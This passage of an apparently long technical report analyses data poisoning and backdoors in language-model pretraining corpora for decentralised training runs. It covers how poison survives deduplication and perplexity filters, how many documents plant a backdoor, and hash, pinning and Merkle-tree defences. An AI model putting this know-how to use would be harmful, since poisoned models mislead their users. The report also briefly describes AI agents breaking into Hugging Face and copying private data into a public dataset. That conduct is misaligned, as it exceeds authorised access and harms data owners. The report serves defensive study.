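This is a real test against deliberately false material, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model on what survived, so they don't know whether it would do any damage. They also tested three published attacks that do change models. In every comparison, the survival rate of the poisoned examples was within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for the clean versions. Those attacks target text classifiers, code completion and later training stages, so the results are only a rough guide to how much poison written for pretraining would survive.

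Checking the content itself is harder. When six language models were used to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, their agreement with human checkers scored between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The human checkers' agreement with each other scored 0.92.

Some curators have a language model reword web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewording removed gibberish and similarly unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the false preference claims kept their meaning.

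### Deduplication

Curators remove repeated documents mainly to avoid wasting computation. The curators of Dolma 3 started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Their deduplication included a step, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), that hashes each document's text and keeps only the newest of any identical copies. Other methods also catch near-duplicates by comparing short runs of words.

Exact deduplication would reduce 250 pages with identical text to one document. But the hash covers the whole page, so the same comment under 250 different articles makes 250 different documents. When Graf and colleagues applied a document-level deduplication filter to their simulated comments, it did not change how many survived.

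Poison written by a program also varies enough to get past deduplication. Common Crawl captured Poison Fountain's feed 14 times in the first half of 2026 and stored 14 different documents, because the service generates a new one for each request. One blogger's homemade crawler trap reused a small set of pages, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Deduplication loses little good data because it keeps one copy of each document, but it doesn't remove poisoned documents that are unique.

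### Perplexity filters

A curator could also discard text that a language model predicts too poorly. This would probably work well against the poison behind the 250-document result, which consisted largely of random tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect such a filter to catch some denial-of-service documents, but expect the documents used for belief manipulation and prompt theft to get past most filters because they are normal English.

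Fluent poison can have lower perplexity than genuine text. Poison Fountain's prose had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for web text from FineWeb. A strict upper limit would have removed a larger share of the real web text than of the poison.

A rare trigger raises perplexity, but averaging over a long document makes the increase small. If a document has 997 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 40, adding a three-token trigger to which the model gives a probability of one in a million per token raises the document's perplexity only to about 41. In a 20-token film review, a single such token would raise it from 40 to about 65. This may be why the only published attack that a perplexity filter detected in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' tests used short reviews. Even for that attack, the filter lowered the survival rate by only 3.4 points, and the published pipelines they reproduced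 don't include it.

Souly and colleagues point out that anomalies are common in real data, so a filter strict enough to catch rare triggers would also flag a lot of clean text.

### Approved sources

An allow-list admits only documents from sources the curator trusts. It would keep out crawler traps, spam on unknown sites and newly bought domains that aren't on the list, however fluent their text is. It can't stop somebody from changing a page on an approved site.

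Wikipedia is an obvious candidate for an allow-list, and it made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, for which Dolma was compiled. Zhang, Rando and colleagues combined this figure with Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset, more than the dose in their main experiments. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the data, the attacker could edit far fewer articles. At the same success rate, about 3,800 edited articles would leave 250 poisoned ones in the snapshot. Curators also tend to be less strict with sources on an allow-list. The OLMo developers, for example, didn't filter Wikipedia for toxic language.

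Training only on a short list of trusted sites would discard a lot of good data and leave far too little text for a large model, because the large public corpora come mostly or entirely from Common Crawl. Hu and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which curators favour trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight, but they didn't test whether it would have kept their backdoor out.

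The opposite approach is to block known bad sources, and there is some evidence of how much this might miss. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving poison or crawler traps. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct generated documents from three of them. It had stored another 4,353 from two sites that no Reddit post in their data had disclosed. Both sites belong to the developer of one of the tools that generate such documents. A blocklist based on the posts would have missed 88.5% of the captured material, even though the people behind it weren't hiding.

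### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

If filters fail, an operator might notice strange behaviour in the finished model and look for the documents that caused it. A public corpus makes this easier, because anybody can search it. The simplest method is to search for the text that the model produced. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, every poisoned document contained the attacker's web address, so one search for it would have found them all.

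This works only after somebody has seen the bad output. Searching for the trigger is less reliable. The model responded 92.0% of the time to file paths that weren't in its training data and 92.2% of the time to those that were, so the exact path from an incident might not be in the corpus. Souly and colleagues also cite work on an attack that taught a model a response to a prompt its training text never contained. A brand preference is hard to search for as well, since thousands of honest reviewers also prefer one company's products.

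Influence methods can, in principle, find documents that share no words with the output. They estimate how much each document contributed to it. If g_d is the gradient of the loss on a document and g_z the gradient of the loss on the suspicious output, a training step of size η on the document lowers the loss on the output by about

η × (g_d · g_z)

With gradients of (2, −1) and (3, 1), the dot product is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so a step of 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.05. A large positive product means that the document pushed the model towards the output. Calculating the product for every document takes about as much computation as another training pass over the whole corpus, and covers only one saved state of the model. The weights change throughout training, so that state may not show what happened earlier.

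Tracing removes good data only if it wrongly flags harmless documents. A legitimate page about a backdoor's subject could easily score high, and someone would have to tell it apart from the poison. Souly and colleagues had the poisoned models and knew which documents were responsible, so they could have measured how well tracing works, but they left backdoor detection to future work. In a run scored by Gauntlet, tracing could also miss poison because peers may have trained on text that isn't in the corpus.

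### From a web page to a working backdoor

The dose experiments start with poison already in the corpus. Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb after its curators had filtered it, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an end-to-end attack. Graf and colleagues came closer, but they studied the two steps separately. They estimated how many comments would reach a corpus, then trained models on doses they had chosen themselves.

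A page of generated nonsense has made it from the live web into a released corpus, though. The page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of such text. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in two of its 2025 crawls. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second, which leaves little doubt about where it came from. Although the text was incoherent, FineWeb's language filter gave it a 98.5% probability of being English.

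Only one page in 36 passed the filters, but nobody had written that text to pass them. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents included. The 2,500 documents that made an agent run a command on 1.4% of prompts would take 1.9 million attempts, and the 500,000 behind the strongest results would take about 385 million.

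Even the lowest of these figures may be too optimistic for the attacker. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged perhaps 50 tokens, against 1,680 for the documents in the gibberish experiment. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match that experiment's 420,000 tokens, and would have to try roughly 6.5 million pages. An attacker who owns websites could avoid this by publishing longer documents.

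## What hashing and pinning guarantee

Filters are meant to keep poisoned documents out of a corpus. Hashing and pinning (fixing a run to one exact version of a corpus) let participants detect changes to documents after someone has recorded that version. An operator who calls a run's data "verified" could be claiming any of four properties, and each needs its own evidence.

| Property | What can establish it | What may still be wrong |
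|---|---|---|
| Correct computation: a peer's update follows from its assigned data | Gradient recomputation | The assigned data may be poisoned. |
| Identical copies: all parties hold the same bytes | Comparing cryptographic hashes | Everybody may hold the same wrong file. |
| Provenance: the bytes are the ones the curator published | A hash that reaches the peer from the curator by a route the attacker doesn't control | The curator may have published poison without knowing it. |
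| Harmless content: training on the text does no damage | No hash can. Filters, human reading and tests of the finished model give partial evidence. | Poison may get past all of them. |

Two peers can have identical copies of a dataset without proof of where it came from. If both download it from the same tampered server, their gradients will still match.

A hash from the curator shows only that a file is the one the curator released. Probably nobody has read most of that file, because curators publish far more than they review. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 85,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb.

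A hash depends only on a file's bytes, so it can't show whether a model would learn something harmful from the text. With a sound hash function, the hash of a poisoned page looks as random as the hash of a clean one. A curator can use the hashes of known poisoned files to reject exact copies, but a copy with one extra space would get through, and Poison Fountain's text changes with every request.

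### The same file before and after hashing

Suppose an outsider publishes a page about router repair that tells readers to turn off the firewall whenever an invented error code, QX-41, appears.

1. On 1 March, a crawler copies the page.
2. On 1 April, the curator's filter accepts it as fluent and informative.
3. On 1 May, the operator tokenises the corpus, and the page ends up in shard 412.
4. On 2 May, the operator hashes the shard and publishes the result, which begins with 7c1e.
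5. On 1 June, a peer downloads the shard, gets 7c1e and trains on it. A validator gets 7c1e too, recomputes the peer's gradient and finds that it matches.

Every check succeeds, and the model trains on the poison.

Suppose instead that the page was harmless when the crawler copied it and told readers only to restart the router. The operator hashes shard 412 on 2 May and gets b290. On 10 May, someone breaks into the operator's storage and swaps in the firewall advice, which makes the shard byte for byte the same as the poisoned one above. On 1 June, a peer downloads the shard, hashes it, gets 7c1e instead of the published b290, and refuses to train on it.

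A hash check detects only changes made after the file was hashed. With a hash recorded on 2 May, the same poisoned file passes if the poison was already there and fails if somebody added it later.

| When somebody records the hash | Later changes that a check can expose | Earlier changes that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| When the curator lists a web address | Different content from the site's owner or from a new owner of the domain | Anything already on the page |
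| When the curator releases a stored corpus | Changes at the dataset host or during download | Poison that the crawler copied and the filters let through |
| When the operator finishes the tokenised shards | Changes in the operator's storage or on the way to the peers | Poison in the corpus, changes at the dataset host before the operator's download, and anything added during tokenisation |

A hash taken when the curator lists an address can expose split-view poisoning, which happens after listing. Frontrunning poisoning is already in the snapshot when anybody first hashes it, so the poisoned data matches the hash.

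### Hash lists for web addresses

For datasets that consist of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues propose that the curator publish a hash of each item along with its address. If x is the image at an address when the curator collects it, the list includes

h = H(x)

where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Somebody who later downloads x′ from that address keeps it only if H(x′) = h. The curator has to calculate h before an attack, because a hash of a replaced image would certify the replacement.

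Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two of the ten datasets in the study, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes, but neither had an official download tool. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, and only one of the six could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script checked them by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program. Larger datasets were easier to fix because 75% of the requests that reached the researchers' domains came from img2dataset, a download tool that now has an optional hash check.

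The defense also rejects many harmless files. The researchers compared the original CC-3M images from 2018 with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. An operator who enforced the hashes would lose the other 1.8 million, about 62% of the images still online. Re-encoding, cropping or resizing an image is enough to change its hash, and the earlier search of CC-3M found almost no suspicious replacements, so nearly all of these changes were probably innocent.

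Perceptual hashes would keep more images, because they give similar results for images that look alike and so tolerate resizing and re-encoding. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. They conclude that preventing split-view poisoning without losing so much data will take a new kind of defense.

Curators of older lists may no longer have the original files. The researchers published backup hashes only for datasets where they had original or nearly original data. Hashes of a nearly original copy can't be used to detect changes that happened before the copy was made.

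Some datasets, such as Common Crawl, have no trusted earlier copy. For these, Carlini and colleagues mention the alternative of trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This suits captioned images better than text for language models, because most useful pages appear only once and curators deliberately remove duplicates.

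### Manifests and hash trees

A corpus of stored text has many files, so its publisher can provide a manifest that lists each file with its hash. The manifest should also fix the number and order of the files. Otherwise, a server could leave out a file or add one, and every listed file it sent would still pass its hash check.

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for 10,000 shards come to 320 kilobytes. An operator can hash the manifest that lists them and publish that one hash. A peer that has the published hash can check the manifest, then use the manifest to check every shard.

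For very large collections, even the manifest is inconvenient. Hashes for the five billion images in LAION-5B would take up 160 gigabytes. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a peer check one item without downloading the whole list. With four shards, a, b, c and d, the publisher hashes each shard, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

root = H( H(H(a)‖H(b)) ‖ H(H(c)‖H(d)) )

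Suppose a peer has the root from a source it trusts and wants to check shard c. It calculates H(c) itself and asks the server for two more hashes, H(d) and H(H(a)‖H(b)), where ‖ means writing one string after the other. It hashes H(c)‖H(d), appends the result to the other hash, hashes again, and compares the final value with the root. If the server had altered c, it could pass this check only by finding false values for the other two hashes that still lead to the right root, which would mean breaking the hash function.

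The number of extra hashes grows by one each time the number of items doubles. A peer needs 14 extra hashes (448 bytes) for a corpus of 10,000 shards, and 33 for five billion images. Two parties whose roots differ can also find the shard on which they disagree by comparing hashes one level at a time from the top of the tree.

### Pinning to a commit

Many dataset hosts store corpora in repositories managed by Git, a program that records successive versions of files. Each recorded version is called a commit. Git calculates the commit's ID by hashing a record that includes the date, the previous commit's ID and a hash covering all the files. The commit ID therefore works like the root of a hash tree. For a very large file, the repository usually stores a short pointer that contains the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit ID covers the file indirectly.

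A branch name such as "main", by contrast, is a label for the latest commit, and anybody with write access can move it. Suppose an operator tells peers to download the "main" version of a corpus. Peer A does so on 1 June. On 3 June, somebody with a stolen password uploads a poisoned shard, and "main" now points to the new commit. Peer B downloads the corpus on 4 June and gets the poisoned shard. If the operator had named the commit that was current on 1 June, both peers would have asked for the same files.

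The curator could also have caused the mismatch by correcting a mistake on 3 June, and an exact gradient check might then wrongly flag an honest peer. Pinning prevents this but also keeps out the correction. If the curator deletes a poisoned document, a pinned run will continue to use the old version until the operator changes the pin. An operator who pins a corpus therefore needs to watch for later corrections and decide whether to adopt them.

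A commit ID covers only what is in the repository. If the repository contains a list of web addresses, the pin fixes the addresses but not the pages they point to. Similarly, pinning a script that downloads the corpus from another server does not fix the corpus.

If the owner deletes the repository, a pinned download fails. That is inconvenient for the operator, but safer than continuing with different data without anyone noticing.

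### Where the hash comes from

If a peer downloads a shard and its hash from the same server, an attacker who controls the server can replace the shard and publish a matching hash. The peer's check will then pass. The hash still catches errors from an interrupted download or a damaged disk. It can also reveal tampering if the peer gets the shard from a mirror or another volunteer instead.

To guard against the server itself, the peer has to verify the hash independently. The operator could build the manifest's hash into the training software, if peers download that software from a different server. The curator could also sign the manifest with a private key kept off the server. Peers could then check the signature with the matching public key, and an attacker would need the private key to sign a false manifest. However, the attacker might also break into the software's repository or trick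 peers into accepting a false public key.

Peers can also compare hashes with each other. This would expose a server that sends a poisoned shard to a few of them, but not one that sends the same poisoned shard to every peer.

Carlini and colleagues suggest using public logs to reduce reliance on maintainers' honesty. The logs would be modelled on certificate transparency, a system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A maintainer would log every version of a dataset's addresses, captions and hashes. If a hacked maintainer gave one person a different version, that person could see that it wasn't in the log. If everybody received the same poisoned version, the log wouldn't show that it was poisoned, but it would show when the dataset changed.

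Pinning protects a run from some break-ins at a dataset host but not others. An attacker with a stolen user account can add a commit, but this doesn't affect runs pinned to an earlier one. An attacker who controls the host's servers might send altered files when a peer requests the old commit. Pinning then protects the run only if the peer's software checks the files against the hashes. Git recalculates hashes when it fetches a repository, but a simpler download tool may save whatever the server sends. If the break-in happens before the operator downloads the corpus and takes its first hash, the altered files become the reference for everyone else.

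In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts FineWeb and many other public corpora. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents had obtained 14 exposed user credentials with write access, and that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Anyone who recorded a corpus's hashes before the break-in can check independently whether it has changed since.

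### Checksums and the MDS format

Programmers also use the word "hash" for some formulas meant only to catch accidental errors. The simplest checksum adds up the numbers in a file. If a shard contains the tokens 120, 45 and 300, its checksum is 465. A disk error that turns 45 into 47 changes the sum to 467, and a peer will notice. But an attacker who changes 45 to 50 can also change 300 to 295, which leaves the sum at 465.

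Modern checksums are much better than this at catching accidental errors. One common choice, xxh64, is very fast and has about 18 billion billion possible results, so a random error has almost no chance of going unnoticed. But it wasn't designed to resist attack, and somebody who can choose a few bytes of a file can make the file produce a given result. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is slower, but it is designed to prevent this.

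MDS is a shard format that lets training programs stream data as they need it. Each MDS dataset has an index that lists its shards and can include hashes of each. According to MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.hashing*, the format accepts the hash functions in Python's standard library, which include SHA-256, and the xxHash family, which includes xxh64. MosaicML's *MDSWriter*, the documentation for the program that creates these shards, gives "None" as the default, so an operator who doesn't ask for a hash gets an index without any. An operator who asks only for xxh64 gets hashes that catch damaged downloads but don't stop a determined attacker.

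MDS also accepts SHA-1, an older cryptographic hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to prepare both files together. Nobody has shown a practical way to match the SHA-1 hash of a file that somebody else has already published, so SHA-1 still protects an honest operator's shards from a later intruder. A dishonest operator, however, might be able to prepare two shards with the same hash, show the clean one to auditors and send the poisoned one to peers. Using SHA-256 avoids this problem. Git's commit IDs also use SHA-1 by default, although current versions check for signs of the known attack.

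### From text to tokens

Even a correct hash from the curator doesn't cover the files most peers download. The curator hashes text files, but the operator turns the text into tokens and writes new files, which have different hashes. Nobody can tell from the hashes alone that the new files came from the curator's.

Suppose the curator's corpus is clean and its hashes are correct. The operator downloads it, checks every file, and tokenises it on a hacked machine, where an intruder adds 250 documents during the process. The operator then hashes the finished shards and publishes a manifest. Every peer gets files that match the manifest, and anyone who checks the curator's corpus will find it intact, but the model also trains on the intruder's 250 documents.

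Other people can detect this if they can repeat the conversion and get the same shards. For that, the operator has to publish:

- the commit ID of the source corpus
- the tokeniser and the version of the software that ran it
- any extra filtering
- the order of the documents, or the random seed that determined it
- the rules for separating documents, cutting long ones and filling shards

Two tokenisation programs can produce shards that contain the same words but have different hashes, for example if one puts an end marker after every document and the other puts it only between documents. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering unless everybody is using the same procedure. Tokenisation should still be easier to reproduce than gradients, because it involves only text and whole numbers, which don't need rounding. A more likely problem is that a program splits the work among several processors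 and writes documents in whatever order they are finished.

An auditor who can't repeat the whole conversion could convert some tokens back into text and search for it in the curator's corpus. This would expose an operator who had used a completely different corpus, but probably not an operator who had added a few documents. The main phase of Covenant-72B covered about 532 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. If 250 of them were poisoned, a random check of a million sequences would have about a 37% chance of including at least one.

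Volunteers could instead share the work of a full check. If the operator published a list of the source documents in each shard, one volunteer could rebuild shard 412 from the curator's text while others rebuilt the rest. Rebuilding a shard would expose any added document, because it would have no source in the corpus. The volunteers wouldn't need powerful graphics cards. A group with a combined speed of ten million tokens a second would tokenise 1.09 trillion in about 30 hours.

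Filtering also creates new files, so there is a similar gap between the crawl and the curator's corpus. Closing it would require rerunning the curator's filters on the original snapshots. The result is harder to reproduce exactly if a filter uses a classifier, because rounding differences could put a borderline page on either side of the threshold.

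## How volunteer runs have sourced, pinned and hashed their data

To rebuild a run's shards, an outsider needs the exact version of the source corpus and a full account of how the operator processed it. Developers of volunteer runs usually name the corpus but say little about its version or processing. The fullest accounts cover Templar's 1.2-billion-parameter model (the earlier Gauntlet run), Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, but the developers' descriptions of their data include neither a commit ID nor a hash. The training programs may still have requested a particular commit or checked a hash, but a reader who has only the papers and model cards can't establish which documents any of the three models trained on.

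### Streaming public text to volunteers

In 2021, 40 volunteers trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, on Bengali Wikipedia and the Bengali part of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Diskin and colleagues had the volunteers stream the text so that people with little disk space could take part. Each machine downloaded a small portion, tokenised it and began training while it fetched more.

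The volunteers received stored text instead of fetching it from the original websites, so nobody could poison the run by buying an expired domain partway through. They still depended on the dataset host throughout the run. Only sahajBERT's training script and settings could show whether their machines requested one fixed commit or the latest version of the dataset.

The data arrived as text, so volunteers could read it without special tools, and anyone else could read the same sources without joining the run. Repeating a peer's calculation would have been harder. If each machine shuffles its own stream, a validator needs both the documents and their order.

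### Who downloaded the LAION-400M images?

Training Transformers Together, a public demonstration that began in 2021, trained a text-to-image model on captioned pictures from LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control part of this dataset by buying cheap expired domains. Whether the demonstration was exposed to that attack depends on who fetched the pictures and when.

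A text-to-image model of this type trains on sequences of codes, which a separate program makes from the pictures. One person can run that program for the whole group. If the organisers did this, the volunteers never contacted the websites, and a domain bought after the organisers' download had no effect on the run. If each volunteer had instead fetched pictures from the listed addresses during training, the run would have been exposed to such purchases until it ended.

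When one person downloads the corpus and every volunteer trains on that copy, the data is informally pinned. But without a published hash, nobody else can confirm what that person downloaded. The corpus's name doesn't show who downloaded it or when, so that evidence would have to come from the data preparation scripts or from the files the volunteers received.

### Approved participants and corpus names

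INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, which Lidin and colleagues compare with Covenant-72B, admitted only approved participants. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, with up to 14 machines at a time. Its data was mainly FineWeb-Edu, with other web text, code and mathematics. Consilience has 40 billion parameters and trained on 1.2 trillion tokens over Psyche, the network that Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes.

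An approved list of participants can't keep out a poisoned page, so for an outsider's attack the source of the text matters more.

Lidin and colleagues list Consilience's sources as FineWeb, its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2, and The Stack v2, a collection of source code. These names alone don't specify the exact data. FineWeb at first drew only on snapshots taken by 2024, but a later release includes the 2025 crawls in which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a page from a crawler trap. Only a model trained on the later release could have seen that page, but developers who used either release could truthfully say they had used FineWeb.

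The Stack v2 differs from an ordinary text corpus because its public release lists identifiers of source files, and users fetch the files from an archive. Unlike a web address, each identifier is calculated from the file's contents, so a downloader can detect a replaced file by repeating the calculation. The corpus's name alone doesn't show whether a developer who fetched the code this way checked it.

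### Templar's assigned pages

Templar's 1.2-billion-parameter run also used FineWeb-Edu. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* reports that the run lasted 20,000 rounds. Each round took 84 seconds according to Learn Bittensor, a guide to the blockchain network that hosted the run, so the whole run would have taken a little over 19 days.

The seed that picked each peer's text selects the same documents for two participants only if they have the same copy of the corpus in the same order. Suppose a peer's copy contains an extra page near the beginning. When the seed selects page 500, the peer trains on the text that the validator has as page 499. The validator then measures how much the update helps on its own page 500 and finds no special improvement. Over many rounds, an honest peer with the wrong version would look like one that ignores its assignment. Gauntlet's scoring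 therefore gives peers a reason to keep their copies consistent, even without a published hash, but it does not detect poisoning if everyone has the same poisoned copy.

Peers could read their assigned text, since they had to train on it. They could also train on other data, so even a perfect record of the corpus and the seeds would not show everything they had used.

### Covenant-72B's hosted shards

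For Covenant-72B, the operator did most of the data handling. Lidin and colleagues tokenised all the text in advance and put the shards in object storage, an online service for large files. Peers downloaded shards before they needed them and replaced used ones in the background.

The peers could still inspect what they received. The shards contained numbers, but the run used Google's public Gemma 3 tokeniser, which can turn them back into text. A peer could pick a few hundred passages and search for them in DCLM, the corpus that supplied the first 1.09 trillion tokens.

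Lidin and colleagues' model card links to a repository called dclm-baseline-1.0-parquet without naming a commit. The "1.0" identifies a release, but anyone with write access can still change the repository's files. Even with a commit ID, an outsider would need the operator's selection rule to know which data the run used, because DCLM-baseline has close to four trillion tokens and the run used less than a third of them.

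The last 14.2 billion tokens are harder to trace. Lidin and colleagues divide this final phase, known as annealing, into five kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Share | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 27% | 3.8 billion |
| Natural web text, repeated to limit forgetting | 25% | 3.6 billion |
| Synthetic web text | 20% | 2.8 billion |
| Code | 15% | 2.1 billion |
| Mathematics | 13% | 1.8 billion |

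The description of this mixture cites two published training recipes but doesn't name the datasets. The model card omits the phase and lists DCLM-baseline for all 1.1 trillion tokens. Poisoned documents would be least diluted in this phase, and no further pretraining followed that might have weakened a backdoor. An audit of the run should probably start with this phase, even though it would have the least information to work from.

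Participants knew early on that the mixture might change. *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report on the run, describes a plan to use DCLM-baseline for the first 1.2 trillion tokens and possibly "custom data mixtures" towards the end. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, but Covenant AI decided what the later shards contained. After pretraining, the company itself fine-tuned the model on another 14.8 billion tokens to make the chat version.

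A complete list of shards would show what data Covenant AI supplied, but not exactly what the model learned from. Covenant AI says it can't count the training tokens precisely, because peers send only pseudo-gradients and can speed up their own software. It estimates the total from the number of active peers and the recommended settings, then corrects for failed uploads. When it notices that peers have become faster, it shortens the time they have for each round.

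### Pluralis-8B's contributors and the text

The operator of the Pluralis-8B run kept the data off contributors' machines. Avraham and colleagues shuffled FineWeb-Edu's 1,630 files together into 10,080 smaller shards, averaging about 129 million tokens each. Each shard mixes data from the original files, so it matches no file that FineWeb-Edu's curators published, and an outsider with a copy of FineWeb-Edu couldn't check a shard without knowing how Pluralis had shuffled the data.

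Pluralis ran the first and last of the model's seven stages itself. Both need the text, because the first turns tokens into lists of numbers and the last compares each prediction with the real next token. Contributors could join only the five middle stages, where their machines received activations, the numbers that one stage passes to the next.

This arrangement may not have hidden the text completely. At each boundary between stages, the model represents a token by 5,120 numbers. Sending all of them over a home connection would take too long, so Avraham and colleagues compress them to about 51. To restore the full list, the receiver adds a fixed set of numbers specific to that token. By their description, both sender and receiver have these fixed numbers. The vocabulary contains only 128,256 tokens, so a machine that has the right fixed numbers for a token can identify it by searching for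 the matching entry.

In describing the compression, Avraham and colleagues don't explain how a middle-stage machine determines which fixed numbers to add. The simplest way would be to send the token's position in the vocabulary, which takes 17 bits, compared with roughly 1,630 bits for the compressed numbers. If the run did this, a contributor with modified software could have recovered the text passing through their machine. This is an inference from the published formula, and only the code could confirm it.

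Such a contributor would have seen around a fifteenth of the text sequences, or more if their machine was fast, because a middle stage typically had about 15 machines. The ordinary software gave contributors no way to check whether those sequences came from FineWeb-Edu, and the work of the middle stages did not require knowing their source.

### Who ran the trainers?

The programs that read Pluralis-8B's shards, called trainers, needed no graphics card. Avraham and colleagues don't say who operated them, but most of the details suggest that Pluralis did. The researchers assigned three shards to each trainer and monitored how much of each shard it had used. When shards ran out, they stopped the trainers and moved them to new shards. They also describe an internal service for setting up cloud machines that could add trainers to a run. Contributors, by contrast, needed a graphics card with at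 least 24 gigabytes of memory and could join only the middle stages.

A capture of Pluralis Research's public dashboard shows the words "All Pluralis" beside the trainer count. This is weak evidence that the company ran every trainer, since the words could be a filter label. Pluralis probably did run them all, though neither source confirms it. The software didn't require this, because the admission server could accept trainers as well as workers.

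Pluralis Research has since changed the design. Its *What is Agora?* describes the September 2026 run, Pluralis-13B, as a test of an upgraded architecture. According to its *Training Architecture*, the machines in the first stage now read the shards themselves, streaming pre-tokenised text. The authorisation service assigns each machine a shard when it joins. Pluralis still runs a central store for coordination records on its own infrastructure.

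The description doesn't specify who may run a first-stage machine. If contributors may, they will receive the tokens directly and can check them against the source corpus, which would make a poisoned corpus easier to discover. They could also replace the assigned text with their own, which contributors to Pluralis-8B couldn't do, so the run would need a way to check that they trained on the assigned text. Pluralis Research's *Overview* lists defenses against hostile peers as future work.

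### What the runs document

In this table, "not found" means that the developers don't mention the point in their descriptions of their data. "Open" means that someone would have to check the run's own code or data files to find out.

| Run | Documented | Documented as absent | Not found, or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | Stored text from Bengali Wikipedia and OSCAR; volunteers streamed, tokenised and could read it | Admission without approval | Open: corpus versions, hashes, download checks |
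| Training Transformers Together | Captioned images from LAION-400M | None | Open: who downloaded the images and when, hashes, download checks |
| INTELLECT-1 | A trillion tokens, mainly from FineWeb-Edu | Admission without approval | Open: corpus versions, tokenising and hosting, hashes, download checks |
| Consilience | FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and The Stack v2 | Admission without approval | Open: proportions, corpus versions, tokenising and hosting, hashes, download checks |
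| Templar 1.2B | FineWeb-Edu; a seed assigned the text; peers could read it and adapt their scripts | Control over how much data each peer processed | Not found: corpus version, dataset host, hashes, download checks |
| Covenant-72B | DCLM, then an annealing mixture; the operator tokenised and hosted the shards; peers downloaded them and could decode them | An approval process for peers; an exact count of the tokens used | Not found: commit, names of the annealing datasets, shard hashes, download checks |
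| Pluralis-8B | FineWeb-Edu, which the operator cut into new shards; contributors received activations | Contributors in the first and last stages; decentralised control of the run | Not found: commit, shard hashes, where the shards were stored |

No entry in the third column concerns hashes. The developers mostly don't discuss hashing, perhaps because they had other problems to explain in papers about training over slow connections. They don't report deciding against it, or trying it and finding it impractical. The gaps are therefore better evidence about what outsiders can check than about what the operators did.

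### Open computing and central data

Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B gave participants a formal say over the training text. Covenant-72B let peers join without approval, and at least 70 contributed to the model, but one group chose, tokenised and hosted the data. Pluralis-8B had 330 contributor machines, none of which needed access to a shard. A peer who objected to the text could leave, but another would soon take their place. Covenant-72B usually had more active peers than it could use, and Pluralis-8B turned away 89% of join requests because it was full.

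Even the computing was less widely distributed than the number of contributors suggests. During a stable period of the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis's machines supplied all the computing power for the first and last stages, about 30% of the pooled total, and the company also had machines in the middle stages. The dashboard capture, apparently from early in the run, shows Pluralis with 92% of the computing power and contributors with 8%. Someone who sees only the number of contributors could easily overestimate how many independent parties were able to notice a problem.

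Having one operator prepare the data, as Lidin and colleagues did, helps keep it consistent across peers. If every peer tokenised the corpus separately, an honest peer with an outdated tokeniser could train on different tokens from the rest. Storing a single copy also gives an intruder fewer places to tamper with the data.

An operator can also correct mistakes quickly. Each Pluralis-8B trainer processed roughly 230 tokens a second at the run's normal speed, so its three shards lasted about 20 days. If a researcher had reported a poisoned document halfway through the run, the model would have trained on 250 billion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens, with about an 80% chance that it hadn't yet reached the document. Pluralis could have found the shard, removed the document and restarted one trainer. In a run where hundreds of people hold their own copies of the data, each of them would have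 to apply the correction.

Covenant-72B falls between these cases. The operator could replace a poisoned shard in storage, but some peers would already have downloaded it. Unless the operator told those peers to download the shard again, they would train on the poisoned version while the validator scored them on the corrected one.

Under central control, an operator's mistake or a break-in on its machines affects everyone. An intruder who altered a Covenant-72B shard in storage could have reached every peer that later downloaded it, though a suspicious peer could have decoded the shard and compared it with DCLM. The same change to a Pluralis-8B shard might have gone unnoticed outside the company, because nobody else needed a copy. A dishonest operator could tamper with the data in the same way. These risks are inferred from the designs, and neither run has reported such tampering.

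Most of the benefits of central preparation come from having one agreed copy of the data, and they would remain if outsiders could inspect that copy. Pluralis could have published its shards without changing how it cut or assigned them, since FineWeb-Edu was already public. Covenant AI had even less reason to treat its shards as confidential, because anybody who joined could download them. The case for central preparation is fairly strong, but it does little to justify not publishing the information others need to check the work.

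### Changes that operators could make

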